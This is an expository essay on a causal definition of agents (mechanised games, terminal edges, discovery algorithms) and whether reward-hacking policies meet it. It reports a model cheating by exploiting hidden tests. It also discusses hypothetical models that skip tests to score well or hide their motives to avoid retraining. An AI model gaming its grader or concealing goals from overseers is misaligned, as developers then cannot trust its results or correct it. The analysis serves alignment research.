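# Identifying agents by causal intervention, and whether reward-hacking policies qualify

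## Causal models, policies and reward hacking

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule a system uses to turn observations into actions. The definition is meant to let researchers find agents by experiment, without assuming which parts of a system make decisions. Reward hacking is a common failure of machine learning in which a system gets a high score from its grader but fails the task its designers intended. The grader is whatever scores the output, such as a test suite, a human rater, a monitor, or a second model that predicts human ratings.

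A language model that cheats on a test suite looks like an agent pursuing a high score, and it may be one. It may also be repeating a habit that was rewarded in training, without any internal representation of the score. The difference affects how the model will behave once the grader changes or is removed, and whether "deception" is the right word for what it does.

### Structural causal models

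A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, giving its value as a function of its causes and some background chance. Take a coding model that hands in a program. Call the submission D. The program either does what the user needed or it doesn't; call that C, for correct. An automatic grader runs its tests on the program and produces a score, G. Two equations cover this much:

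C = f(D, u)

G = g(D, v)

Here u and v stand for whatever the model leaves unexplained, such as an ambiguous request or a flaky test. The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the second variable's equation depends on the first, so this graph has arrows from D to C and from D to G. It has no arrow from C to G because the grader has access only to the code, not to whether the code is correct. Correct programs usually pass their tests, so C and G tend to rise and fall together, but this is because both depend on D.

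Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with another, in the simplest case a constant. Suppose an engineer edits the records so that one submission gets full marks whatever the tests found. The equation for G becomes "G = 1", anything that depends on the score changes accordingly, and D and C stay the same. If the client instead rewrites the specification afterwards so that a faulty program counts as correct, C changes but the score does not. Someone who knew only that C and G were correlated would expect the score to change too, which is why a causal model needs more than correlations.

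*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds on Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which runs from predictions based on observed data, through interventions, to counterfactuals. A counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened, such as what a submission that scored 0.4 would have scored under other tests. To answer it, one infers the background chance factors from what happened, replaces the equation for the variable being changed, and recomputes the outcome. Each step up the hierarchy needs stronger assumptions about how the variables work.

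An intervention can also be "soft", meaning the new equation still depends on the variable's causes. Giving half the marks for passing tests and half for readable code would be a soft intervention on G.

The distinction between fixing a value and changing a mechanism matters more here. Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which represents how that variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of G is the scoring rule, and the mechanism of D is the decision rule. Setting G to 1 for one submission leaves the scoring rule unchanged, so the next submission faces the same tests. Replacing the scoring rule is a mechanism intervention. Kenton and colleagues imagine the same situation repeated many times. A mechanism intervention holds in every round, so a decision-maker that learns from earlier rounds can adapt to it. An intervention on a value happens in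 only one round, after the learning has settled, so the decision-maker cannot adapt to it.

Kenton and colleagues drop an assumption that causal modellers usually make, which is that mechanisms are independent of one another. Under that assumption, changing how rain wets the pavement doesn't change how the sprinkler works. But if something in the system makes decisions, its decision rule may well depend on how the rest of the world works. An arrow from the scoring rule to the decision rule represents that dependence.

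### Decisions, utilities and the timing of a change

Game theorists represent such situations as causal games, which sort variables into decision, utility and chance variables. A decision variable has no equation until a decision-maker supplies one by choosing a decision rule, given the information available at that point. Each decision-maker tries to maximize the expected total of its utility variables. All other variables are chance variables. Once every decision-maker has chosen a rule, the game becomes an ordinary causal model that can be used to compute each decision-maker's expected utility.

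The effect of a change to a game depends greatly on whether it comes before or after the players choose their decision rules. Hammond and colleagues show this with a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and chooses whether to go to university. An automated hiring system has data on the worker's education but not their temperament. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

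In one equilibrium of this game (a set of rules that neither side gains by changing alone), nobody goes to university, and the system hires people without degrees and rejects graduates. If the worker is forced to attend after those rules are in place, the worker loses 1.5 on average and gets no job, ending up at −1.5. If attendance is made compulsory before the hiring system settles its rule, a degree carries no information about temperament. The firm's best rule is then to hire every graduate, and the worker gets 5 minus 1.5, or 3.5. Hammond and colleagues instead calculate the case where a lottery, set before the system chooses its rule, sends workers to university half the time, and the worker gets 4.25 on average.

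In a model with mechanism variables, a post-policy change is an intervention on an ordinary variable, and a pre-policy change is an intervention on a mechanism. They differ in whether the decision-maker knows about the change when it chooses its decision rule. Timing matters only insofar as it affects that knowledge. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the scheme to mixed cases, in which each decision-maker responds only to the interventions visible to it.

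### The policy and the process that trains it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gets positive reward for moving a mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, the training procedure makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Developers of large language models first train them on vast amounts of internet text, then use reinforcement learning to teach skills such as mathematics and coding.

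A trained model's policy is the rule that its fixed weights carry out, while the training process includes both that policy and the procedure that updates it from reward. If the scoring rule changes during training, the weights will shift until the model produces whatever now scores well, but changing the rule after training has ended leaves the weights as they are.

The second case is complicated, though, because a fixed rule can contain conditions. A model with frozen weights might open the grading script in its working folder, find what the script checks for, and submit a program to match. Given a different script, it would submit a different program, even though its weights were the same. Much of the difficulty is in deciding whether this amounts to adapting a policy or only to carrying out one policy on two inputs.

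### Reward hacking

Designers rarely reward the thing they want, because it happens too seldom to learn from or is too hard to specify. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and returning to the surface. Almost no learning system gets that far, so researchers commonly train on the game's running score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring entries had learned to stay in the early levels killing monsters. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

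Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, make the idea exact. Let R be the reward that the training process actually uses, often called the proxy, and let R* be the intended reward, which the learner never observes. For a policy π and any reward function r, write the expected return as

J(π, r) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

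J(π, R) is the total reward over time, averaged over everything that might happen when the system follows π. The situation and action at step t are sₜ and aₜ, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A training update from π to π′ induces reward hacking when it improves the policy by the proxy reward R, so that J(π′, R) > J(π, R), but makes it worse by the intended reward R*, so that J(π′, R*) < J(π, R*).

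Opryshko and colleagues built a small grid world in which the task is to move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points each time the learner presses it. A learner that maximises the observed reward keeps returning to that cell and moves the box down in the process.

The definition from Opryshko and colleagues covers a step of training. People use the term "reward hacking" more loosely for a finished model, and in the coding example it means a submission with a high G and a failed C. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had previously evaluated on the same harness, the software that lets a model work through a task with tools. For example, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions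 that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. METR defines cheating as improving a result through bugs in the evaluation environment or through strategies that the task disallows. Both definitions concern what a system does and how that scores, and leave open why the system does it.

### Reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use a separate term, reward-seeking, for why a model behaves as it does. A model is reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers evaluation graders and deployment monitors as well as the training reward. They allow the degree to vary with the setting, so one model might seek reward on coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. The definition applies whether a model seeks approval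 for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. Suppose that training rewarded a coding model whenever it marked difficult tests as "skipped". The model might learn only the rule "if a test looks hard, skip it", with no representation of a grader. It would be hacking its reward, and with its weights frozen it would keep skipping hard tests even after an engineer told it that skips now lowered its score. An older example is a system trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over three targets as they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues exclude that system from their definition because it had no awareness of its situation, though they concede that the boundary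 is not sharp.

A reward-seeker whose grader is thorough will write correct code every time, because only correct code scores well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the reward-seeker's output can be identical to that of a model that does what they intend.

### Whether the score is the reason

The coding example needs one more variable, K, for whether the model, with its present dispositions, keeps its influence on what happens later. Training strengthens whatever produced high-scoring behaviour and weakens the rest, so the score affects K, and the graph needs an arrow from G to K. The 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a similar but fuller graph for a coding system, running from its actions through tests passed and reward to its influence in deployment. The arrows describe consequences, which hold regardless of the model's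 goals. A high score strengthens a mere habit of skipping tests just as surely as it strengthens a scheme to get a high score.

Several quite different models could therefore produce the same submissions. One might care about G, while another might care about K and treat the score as a means to it. The essay describes a test that would separate these two, in which developers credibly offer high reward for some harmful act and the model has reason to expect that they will train the tendency away if it accepts. A model that seeks reward takes the offer, while one that seeks lasting influence turns it down to keep its motives hidden. A third possibility is what the essay calls a kludge, a patchwork of narrow motives and fixed habits that together happen to score well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, objects that people who observe a lot of reward hacking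 often don't ask which of these explains it. It argues that a capable reward-seeker has an incentive to find new ways to score well as they become available, whereas a patchwork tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to carry over to strategies nobody has tried.

The claim that the model chooses D because of G can be read in two ways. The first is historical. Past scores shaped the weights, so every model trained by reinforcement learning behaves as it does because of its scores, including one that skips tests out of habit. The second reading is harder and concerns the policy itself, namely whether the submission depends on what that submission would score. In a causal game, this is the question of whether D is a decision at all and, if so, whether the utility belongs on C, G or K. Records of submissions and scores can't settle that question if the intended task and the grader always favoured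 the same program. Someone has to change how submissions lead to scores, in a way the system can learn about, while leaving correctness unchanged, and see whether the submissions change.

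## The causal definition of an agent and the procedure for finding one

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if its output depends on what that output achieves. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would charge a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price and it knew about the change. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent. Its size is optimal for stopping the water, but would stay the same if someone fitted a wider pipe.

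Kenton and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons: it picks an action because it expects the action to lead to an outcome it wants. Nobody can observe expectations or wants directly, so they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects and it knew about the difference. Decision theory and game theory also treat agents as choosing policies for their consequences, but they take the decision-makers and their goals as given, while the causal definition doesn't need either in advance.

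Safety researchers already drew graphs of training set-ups, marking decisions and utilities, to work out what a system would have an incentive to influence. But these graphs relied on the modeller's guess about which parts of the set-up make decisions. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer the definition partly as a way to check that guess by experiment.

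### The mouse and its mechanisms

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. D is the mouse's choice, X is its final position, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The choice affects the position, and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, so the causal graph is D → X → U.

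A mechanised model adds one mechanism variable for each ordinary variable. The mechanism of X is the iciness of the floor, p; that of U is the cheese distribution, q; and that of D is the mouse's decision rule. The graph now has arrows between ordinary variables, from each mechanism to its variable, and possibly between mechanisms. Arrows between ordinary variables may not form a loop, but those between mechanisms may, because in a two-player game each player's best rule can depend on the other's.

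Kenton and colleagues adapted this model from the mechanised games of Hammond and colleagues, in which decisions and utilities are already labelled. They removed the labels because they want to discover which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

The mouse's graph has an arrow from the cheese distribution to the decision rule, even though the mouse moves first and finds the cheese afterwards. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe this pattern as a kind of backwards causality. The mouse has learned from earlier rounds where the cheese tends to be, so nothing travels back in time. But an arrow from the way a later event works to the way an earlier one works is what one would expect if something were acting for the sake of the later event.

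### Terminal edges

The mouse's decision rule depends on the iciness as well as on the cheese, but the mouse presumably has no interest in ice, so an arrow into the rule is not enough to show what the mouse wants. To tell goals from obstacles, an experimenter has to disconnect parts of the system and see which responses remain.

The tool for this is a structural mechanism intervention, which changes the mechanism of a variable so that the variable no longer depends on its ordinary causes. For a variable V with mechanism Ṽ, an intervention that sets Ṽ to ṽ is structural if

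Pr(V | parents of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ))

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. V can still vary by chance. An experimenter who picks the mouse up and drops it in a random square, whatever move it made, has made a structural intervention on X. The change lasts, so the mouse can learn that its moves have stopped mattering.

Now suppose there is an arrow from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow a terminal edge if two things hold:

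- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after structural interventions have cut W off from everything it directly affects.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism after structural interventions have cut V off from everything V directly affects.

The procedure cuts W's effects to find out whether W matters in itself or only for what it causes. It also cuts V's effects to find out whether V was adapting to bring about some effect or only changing along with W.

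In one design for a content recommender, the click predictor merely shifts in response to people, without pursuing a goal. Tom Everitt, one of the co-authors, and others had earlier proposed stopping recommenders from pushing users towards extreme opinions by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. If engineers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions. That puts an arrow from the mechanism of people's opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks. But predicted clicks have no further effects in the graph, so there is nothing to cut that could make the response disappear, and the arrow is not terminal.

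The arrow still matters for safety. The recommender's policy depends on how clicks are predicted, which depends on how recommendations change opinions. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on users, because the policy adapts to how they can be influenced. The original graph, which left out the mechanisms, had suggested that the design was safe.

### Algorithm 1: drawing and labelling the graph

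The basic step, which Kenton and colleagues call leave-one-out causal discovery, tests whether one variable, W, directly affects another, V. The experimenter fixes every other variable by intervention, sets W to one value and then another, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it changes under any setting of the other variables, there is an arrow from W to V. Fixing the other variables blocks indirect effects. For example, the mouse's move (D) affects whether it gets the cheese (U) only by changing where it ends up. Once the experimenter fixes the mouse's position, the move makes no difference, so there is no arrow from D to U. The method also works when mechanisms form loops, because only one variable is free to respond at a time.

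Algorithm 1 uses this step to build the whole graph:

1. Run leave-one-out discovery on the ordinary variables and the mechanisms together.
2. Sort the arrows by type. If some variable doesn't have exactly one mechanism, or an arrow is of a type that the model doesn't allow, stop and report an error.
3. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the source variable off from its effects and vary its mechanism. If the mechanism at the other end still responds, mark the arrow as terminal.
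4. Cut the variable at the other end off from its own effects and vary the source mechanism again. If the response is still there, remove the mark.

The procedure requires many experiments. The mouse's world has six variables, counting mechanisms, and therefore thirty ordered pairs to test. Replying to a question about his team's post on the AI Alignment Forum, lead author Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. Read literally, the algorithm may also have to try every joint setting of the remaining variables for each pair, and each added variable multiplies the number of settings. The paper mentions faster discovery methods, which usually require extra assumptions.

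Mechanisms are also harder to measure than ordinary variables. To determine the mouse's decision rule, one has to watch the mouse over many rounds after it has finished learning. Kenton and colleagues concede that complete precision would require infinitely many rounds.

### Which changes flip the mouse's choice

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by ending up on the right when the cheese is there or by sliding left when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is

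pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70 with the original numbers. Going left succeeds whenever going right would fail, so its chance is 0.30. The advantage of going right simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Going right is therefore better when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and going left is better when they fall on opposite sides.

| p (ends up where it aimed) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best move |
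|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |

Moving most of the cheese to the left flips the mouse's best move, so Algorithm 1 draws an arrow from the cheese distribution to the decision rule. Lowering p to 0.25 also flips it, because the ice now usually carries the mouse the wrong way and the mouse has to aim left to land on the right. Algorithm 1 therefore draws an arrow from the iciness to the decision rule too. Making both changes together leaves the best move unchanged, which is one reason to vary a single mechanism at a time.

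In the last row of the table, the floor is more slippery but going right is still the best choice, so even a mouse that understood the change perfectly would behave as before. An experimenter who tried only this intervention would wrongly conclude that the mouse took no account of the ice.

Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph, so there is nothing to cut there, and the mouse still responds to the cheese distribution. The experimenter can cut the mouse's choice off from its effects by putting the mouse in the right-hand square every time, whichever way it tried to go. Both moves then have the same chance of success, whatever q is, so the mouse has no reason to change its rule when the cheese distribution changes, and the response disappears. The arrow from the cheese distribution therefore meets both conditions and is terminal.

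The arrow from the iciness fails the test. To cut position off from its effects, the experimenter hands out cheese nine times in ten regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then gains nothing by allowing for the ice, and its rule stops responding to p, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

### Algorithm 2: reading off the agents

Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. For each terminal edge, it labels the variable at the receiving end a decision and the variable at the source a utility. It labels all other variables chance variables. It then assigns any two decisions or utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them, whichever direction the edges run.

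In the mouse example, this makes D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable, and there is one agent. A system with no terminal edges has no agents, and its graph is an ordinary causal graph.

The grouping step matters in systems with several parts, such as an actor-critic system, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's goal as getting a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's goal as making its estimates match the actual reward. If an experimenter changes how actions affect the environment, the critic's rule changes because its old estimates would now be wrong. The actor's rule doesn't change if the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, since the actor responds only to the estimates. The terminal edges therefore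 fall into two separate groups, and Algorithm 2 finds two agents.

In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used an actor-critic system to question whether incentive graphs could be trusted. A graph in which only the critic was an agent seemed reasonable, but it wrongly implied that the system had no incentive to influence its environment or its reward. The actor and critic together do try to influence both. Applying the algorithms shows that the graph left out the actor's decision and its associated utility.

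### Theorem 1 and what it assumes

If a system is a causal game and satisfies five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 on experimental data from the system returns exactly the graph of that game, with the right arrows, decisions, utilities and division into agents (Theorem 1).

The proof constructs an experiment for any decision that can affect one of its owner's utilities. The experimenter sets every variable on the path between them to pass the decision along, so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 1 and choosing 0 gives a utility of 0. All other variables ignore the decision. The agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last step, so that choosing 0 gives a utility of 1, and the agent switches to 0. Because the agent switches, there is an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the decision rule. If the experimenter now cuts the decision off from its effects,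 every rule does equally well and the agent stops switching, so the arrow is terminal. Conversely, a variable that is not a utility can matter to an agent only through its effects, so an optimal agent has no reason to respond to it once those effects are cut.

The most important assumption is the second in the paper's list. It requires each agent to maximise its expected utility, given what the others do, after any set of mechanism interventions and in every situation that could arise. Real animals and learning systems fall short of this because they explore, keep old habits for a while and settle for good enough. The model leaves out the learning process and includes only the rule the agent settles on, which the theorem assumes is the best one. The framework of Hammond and colleagues is more permissive. It lets the modeller specify how each player picks a rule, and even allows players who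 choose at random or minimise their own utility. The guarantee in Theorem 1 doesn't extend to such players.

Responding optimally to a change also requires knowing about it. Hammond and colleagues assume that all players know how the game works, and they set aside cases of partial knowledge. An experimenter can often explain the change to a person, but a mouse has to learn about it from repeated trials. If someone moves the cheese overnight and the mouse still goes right the next morning, it may be indifferent to cheese or it may not know that the cheese has moved. A failure to respond therefore counts against agency only if there is separate evidence that the system knew about the change.

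The third assumption is that an agent has a fixed order of preference among rules that do equally well and always picks the first. Without this assumption, a mouse whose moves no longer mattered might go right under one cheese distribution and left under another. Algorithm 1 would count that as a response and wrongly remove the terminal mark.

The fourth assumption is that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. It rules out cases where something that isn't a decision adapts for the sake of its effects, which Algorithm 2 would wrongly label a decision. The theorem therefore shows only that the procedure recovers the agents in a system already known to be a game. When the procedure finds a terminal edge in an unfamiliar system, the case for calling that system an agent depends on the definition, not the proof.

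The fifth assumption is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, and can do so in a way the agents can notice. This is unrealistic in most physical settings but realistic in a computer simulation, where Kenton and colleagues expect automated discovery to be most useful.

*Discovering Agents* also gives weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 will still find a decision, though it may also label variables as decisions when they aren't. The graph must include the utility, or a variable on the way to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to change which policy is best, in a way that the agent can respond to. The journal version's abstract qualifies the claim more than the original does. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) states that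 the algorithm discovers the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

### Two agents with one utility

The first assumption in the list is, roughly, that each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group, and that no two agents' groups are connected to each other. Kenton and colleagues describe it as the assumption most likely to exclude cases of interest.

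An assistance game breaks this rule. A human and a robot both want the human's preferences to be satisfied. The human knows those preferences, while the robot has to infer them from what the human does. Each makes two decisions, and all four affect their shared utility. Kenton and colleagues believe that Algorithm 1 draws the right graph for this system. But Algorithm 2 finds terminal edges running from the shared utility to all four decision rules, treats everything they connect as one group, and reports the human and the robot as a single agent.

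The algorithm identifies agents by their goals, so it cannot tell two agents with one goal from one agent with two bodies. In the case of the human and the robot, the best way for the human to signal a preference depends on how the robot will interpret the signal, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the human signals, so the arrows between their decision rules form a loop. The procedure might be able to separate the human from the robot if it required each agent's own decision rules to be free of loops. Kenton and colleagues suggest a condition of this kind but leave it to future work.

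The assumption also excludes an agent whose choice can affect its own utility only by changing how another player behaves. In a two-player example, the algorithms label such an agent's decision and utility as chance variables, and so miss the agent.

### Dennett's stance and the compression approach

Dennett's own account of agency is less demanding. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three ways of explaining a system. The physical stance explains it by its physical properties, the design stance by how it was built to work, and the intentional stance by its beliefs and desires. Roughly, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is the most useful of the three.

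Anything with outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. One could say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill or, as Abel and colleagues suggest, to convince all observers that it is a rock. One could also say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. Separating real goals from trivial ones requires some further principle.

Kenton and colleagues say that their definition can be read either as an elaboration of the intentional stance or as an alternative to it. On the first reading, it explains why the stance is useful. Knowing that a firm wants profit helps someone predict its prices under market conditions that have never occurred, whereas believing that a rock wants to block a pipe leads to a bad prediction as soon as the pipe gets wider. On the second reading, Dennett's account is about what helps an observer, while the causal definition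 is about what the system itself would do. The two accounts could disagree about a trained model with frozen weights, which might be easiest to predict by its goals even though its policy no longer changes.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already formalised the intentional stance mathematically in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system either as a device, by its output for each input, or as an agent, by what it optimises, and calculate from its behaviour how probable each description is. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as a test of compression, meaning that stating an agent's objective should be a much shorter way to describe its behaviour.

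Their first objection is that the test doesn't work on very simple systems. The mouse makes a single choice between left and right, and "goes right" is already about as short as a description can be, so stating a goal can't shorten it. Their second objection is that compression depends only on what a system actually does. The rock in the pipe does just what an optimal pipe-blocker would do, so the test could classify it as an agent.

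The causal definition handles both cases, because even a one-choice policy can change when circumstances do, and a rock's size can't. But it needs more evidence than the method of Orseau and colleagues, which can be applied to a recording of behaviour. The causal test requires someone to change the world and let the system learn of the change.

### Objections from other researchers

Ryan Carey, who worked on causal games with Hammond, raised a more basic problem in the comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues. Carey wrote that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but physical systems don't come divided like that. To apply the definition to an animal, one has to know what counts as its policy, and which of the things that shape the policy count as representing the animal's influence on the world, since an action can't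 literally cause itself. Is a spinal reflex a policy? When an ant decides to fight, does the decision come from a representation of wanting to save its queen, and how accurate would its beliefs about the battle have to be? Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the paper did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

Everitt agreed that the method depends on the division, but replied that a repeated game supplies one. The paper's appendix shows how, using a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. With two rounds, the learner's policy in round two depends on its choice and reward in round one, and that reward depends on how rewards work in round one (the reward mechanism). Removing the first round's choice and reward from the graph leaves a direct arrow from the round-one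 reward mechanism to the round-two policy. Merging the two reward mechanisms into one variable, and the two policies into another, then produces a mechanised graph with a terminal edge from the reward mechanism to the policy. The modeller only has to name the choice and the reward.

This answers part of the objection by showing where the mechanisms come from when a situation repeats and the system learns between rounds. It doesn't cover situations without clear rounds, or systems that change their approach during a round.

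Everitt's answer about the spinal reflex was that evolution did the adapting, since a different ancestral environment would have given humans a different reflex. The ant's behaviour is similar. Everitt contrasted both with what might be called "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but described these ideas as only half-developed. Everitt saw the work's main value as conceptual and thought it hardly mattered whether anyone had a practical algorithm for finding the graphs.

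The test may also be too easy to pass. Algorithm 1 draws an arrow whenever two distributions differ, however slightly, and a single terminal edge is enough to make a variable a decision. Suppose moving the cheese changed how often a mouse went left from 10 per cent to 11 per cent. If that response met the conditions for a terminal edge, the mouse would count as an agent, just like one that switched completely. Theorem 1 avoids this problem only by assuming that agents respond optimally. In a real experiment the data are noisy, so the researcher still has to set a threshold for how large a difference counts.

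MacDermott and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original paper, treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, by making changes that last for different lengths of time, and how effectively it adapts, by comparing its performance with and without the change. One can also record which changes of environment and which changes of goal the system copes with. They connect this with Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person adapts to cold by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. MacDermott and colleagues set no minimum on any of these scales, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict about a borderline system has to choose one.

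## Whether a policy that games its grader meets the definition

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to trained systems themselves and find that most do not meet it. They begin with a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater it controls with a cooling unit, the thermostat still switches the unit on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat is not an agent, because its behaviour doesn't change even when it defeats the thermostat's purpose. But designers who knew about the cooling unit would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process does adapt and is an agent. In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Everitt described the thermostat as inheriting its agency from its designers.

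Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Most trained systems would follow a different policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment, so the training process is an agent, while the learned policy, "in general", is not. A finished model's decision rule in the mechanised graph is whatever its weights compute. Those weights are fixed, so changing the scoring rule doesn't change them, and no arrow runs into the decision rule. The model's output is therefore a chance variable, because it lacks the incoming terminal edge that marks a variable as responding for the sake of its effects.

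The thermostat responds to temperature as an input to its rule. It would meet the definition only if the rule itself would change when switching the unit on had different consequences. A frozen language model can likewise respond to a very wide range of inputs while following the same rule.

Kenton and colleagues write "in general" without specifying the exceptions. They say that finding goal-directed behaviour will often require including the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. A frozen policy that games its grader may fail the test and still be very good at getting high scores, because an agent made it.

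### Changing what scores well

In the coding example, the submission, D, affects both correctness, C, and the score, G. The score affects whether the model keeps its influence, K. Suppose the model faces a hard test and can either attempt it or mark it as skipped. Under the original scoring rule, a skip counts as a pass, so skipping earns 0.9 on average and attempting earns 0.6. Under a new rule, a skip counts as a failure, so skipping earns 0.2 and attempting still earns 0.6. The new rule reverses which submission scores best but doesn't change the user's needs or whether a given submission is correct.

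Kenton and colleagues intend their procedure for thought experiments as well as real ones, but they don't discuss this example. The verdicts in the table come from applying their definitions and are not published results.

| System | What it does once skips count as failures | Is the arrow from scoring rule to decision rule terminal? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a habit of skipping hard tests | Keeps skipping | There is no arrow | Not an agent |
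| Training process | Shifts the weights until the model attempts the tests | Yes | Agent, with the score as its utility |
| Frozen model that reads the scoring rule in its prompt | Attempts the tests | Depends on how one draws the prompt | Depends on the same choice |
| Model that wants a high score only to keep K | Attempts the tests | No, provided K is in the graph | Agent, with K as its utility |

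The habit is the easiest case. The model skips hard tests even when an engineer puts the new rule in the prompt, so neither D nor G gets a special label. This puts the model in the same class as a rock that happens to block a pipe. That seems a little unfair, and a thermostat is a closer comparison, because the rock fits the pipe by accident, whereas training produced the habit because it scored well.

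The training process passes. If the new rule stays in force, updates make skipping rarer until the model attempts the tests, so the decision rule responds to the scoring rule. To check that the response is for the sake of the score, an experimenter can make the grader ignore the submission and hand out marks by lottery. Changing the odds of the lottery then gives training no reason to prefer one submission to another. (In practice the weights would drift a little, which the theory's assumption about ties rules out.)

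Changing what the user needs without changing the tests has no effect on training. In the graph, G is therefore the training process's utility and C is a chance variable, even though the developers wanted C.

For this system it makes sense to leave K out of the graph. When Kenton and colleagues derive a mechanised graph from a repeated bandit problem, the arrow between mechanisms already includes the learner's update from one round to the next. In the training process, K is largely that update, because it represents which dispositions the score strengthens. Drawing K as an ordinary variable too would count the same influence twice, and cutting that influence would switch off the learning that the experiment is meant to observe.

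### The prompt as observation or mechanism

Suppose a model with frozen weights has a prompt that includes a notice about grading. The model skips tests if the notice says that skipped tests pass, and attempts them if it says that skipped tests fail. One can describe this behavior as a single rule with two inputs or as a change from one rule to another, and the definition gives a different verdict for each description.

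Suppose the modeller draws the notice as an observation, an ordinary variable with an arrow into D. The decision rule is then the whole function from notices to submissions, and the model's weights keep it constant. To test for an arrow from the scoring rule, the experimenter has to vary that rule and hold everything else fixed, including the notice. The notice therefore still lists marks for skips, even though the grader now deducts them. The model keeps skipping, just as the thermostat keeps running the cooling unit, so by this test it is not an agent.

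Alternatively, we can count the notice as part of the mechanism. The policy is then the weights plus a standing notice, and the decision rule maps tasks to submissions. When the developers change the scoring rule and update the notice to match, the decision rule changes from "skip hard tests" to "attempt them". If they announce that marks no longer depend on the submission, a model that was pursuing marks has nothing left to respond to. The arrow from the scoring rule to the decision rule is terminal, so the frozen model is an agent with the score as its utility.

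Kenton and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in earlier work on learners whose actions a human can override. The graph in that work showed the policy as an ordinary variable with an arrow from the overriding to it, as though the learner could see, when it acted, whether the human would step in. Kenton and colleagues redrew the graph so that the learner sees only its situation when it acts, while its decision rule depends on how overriding works in general.

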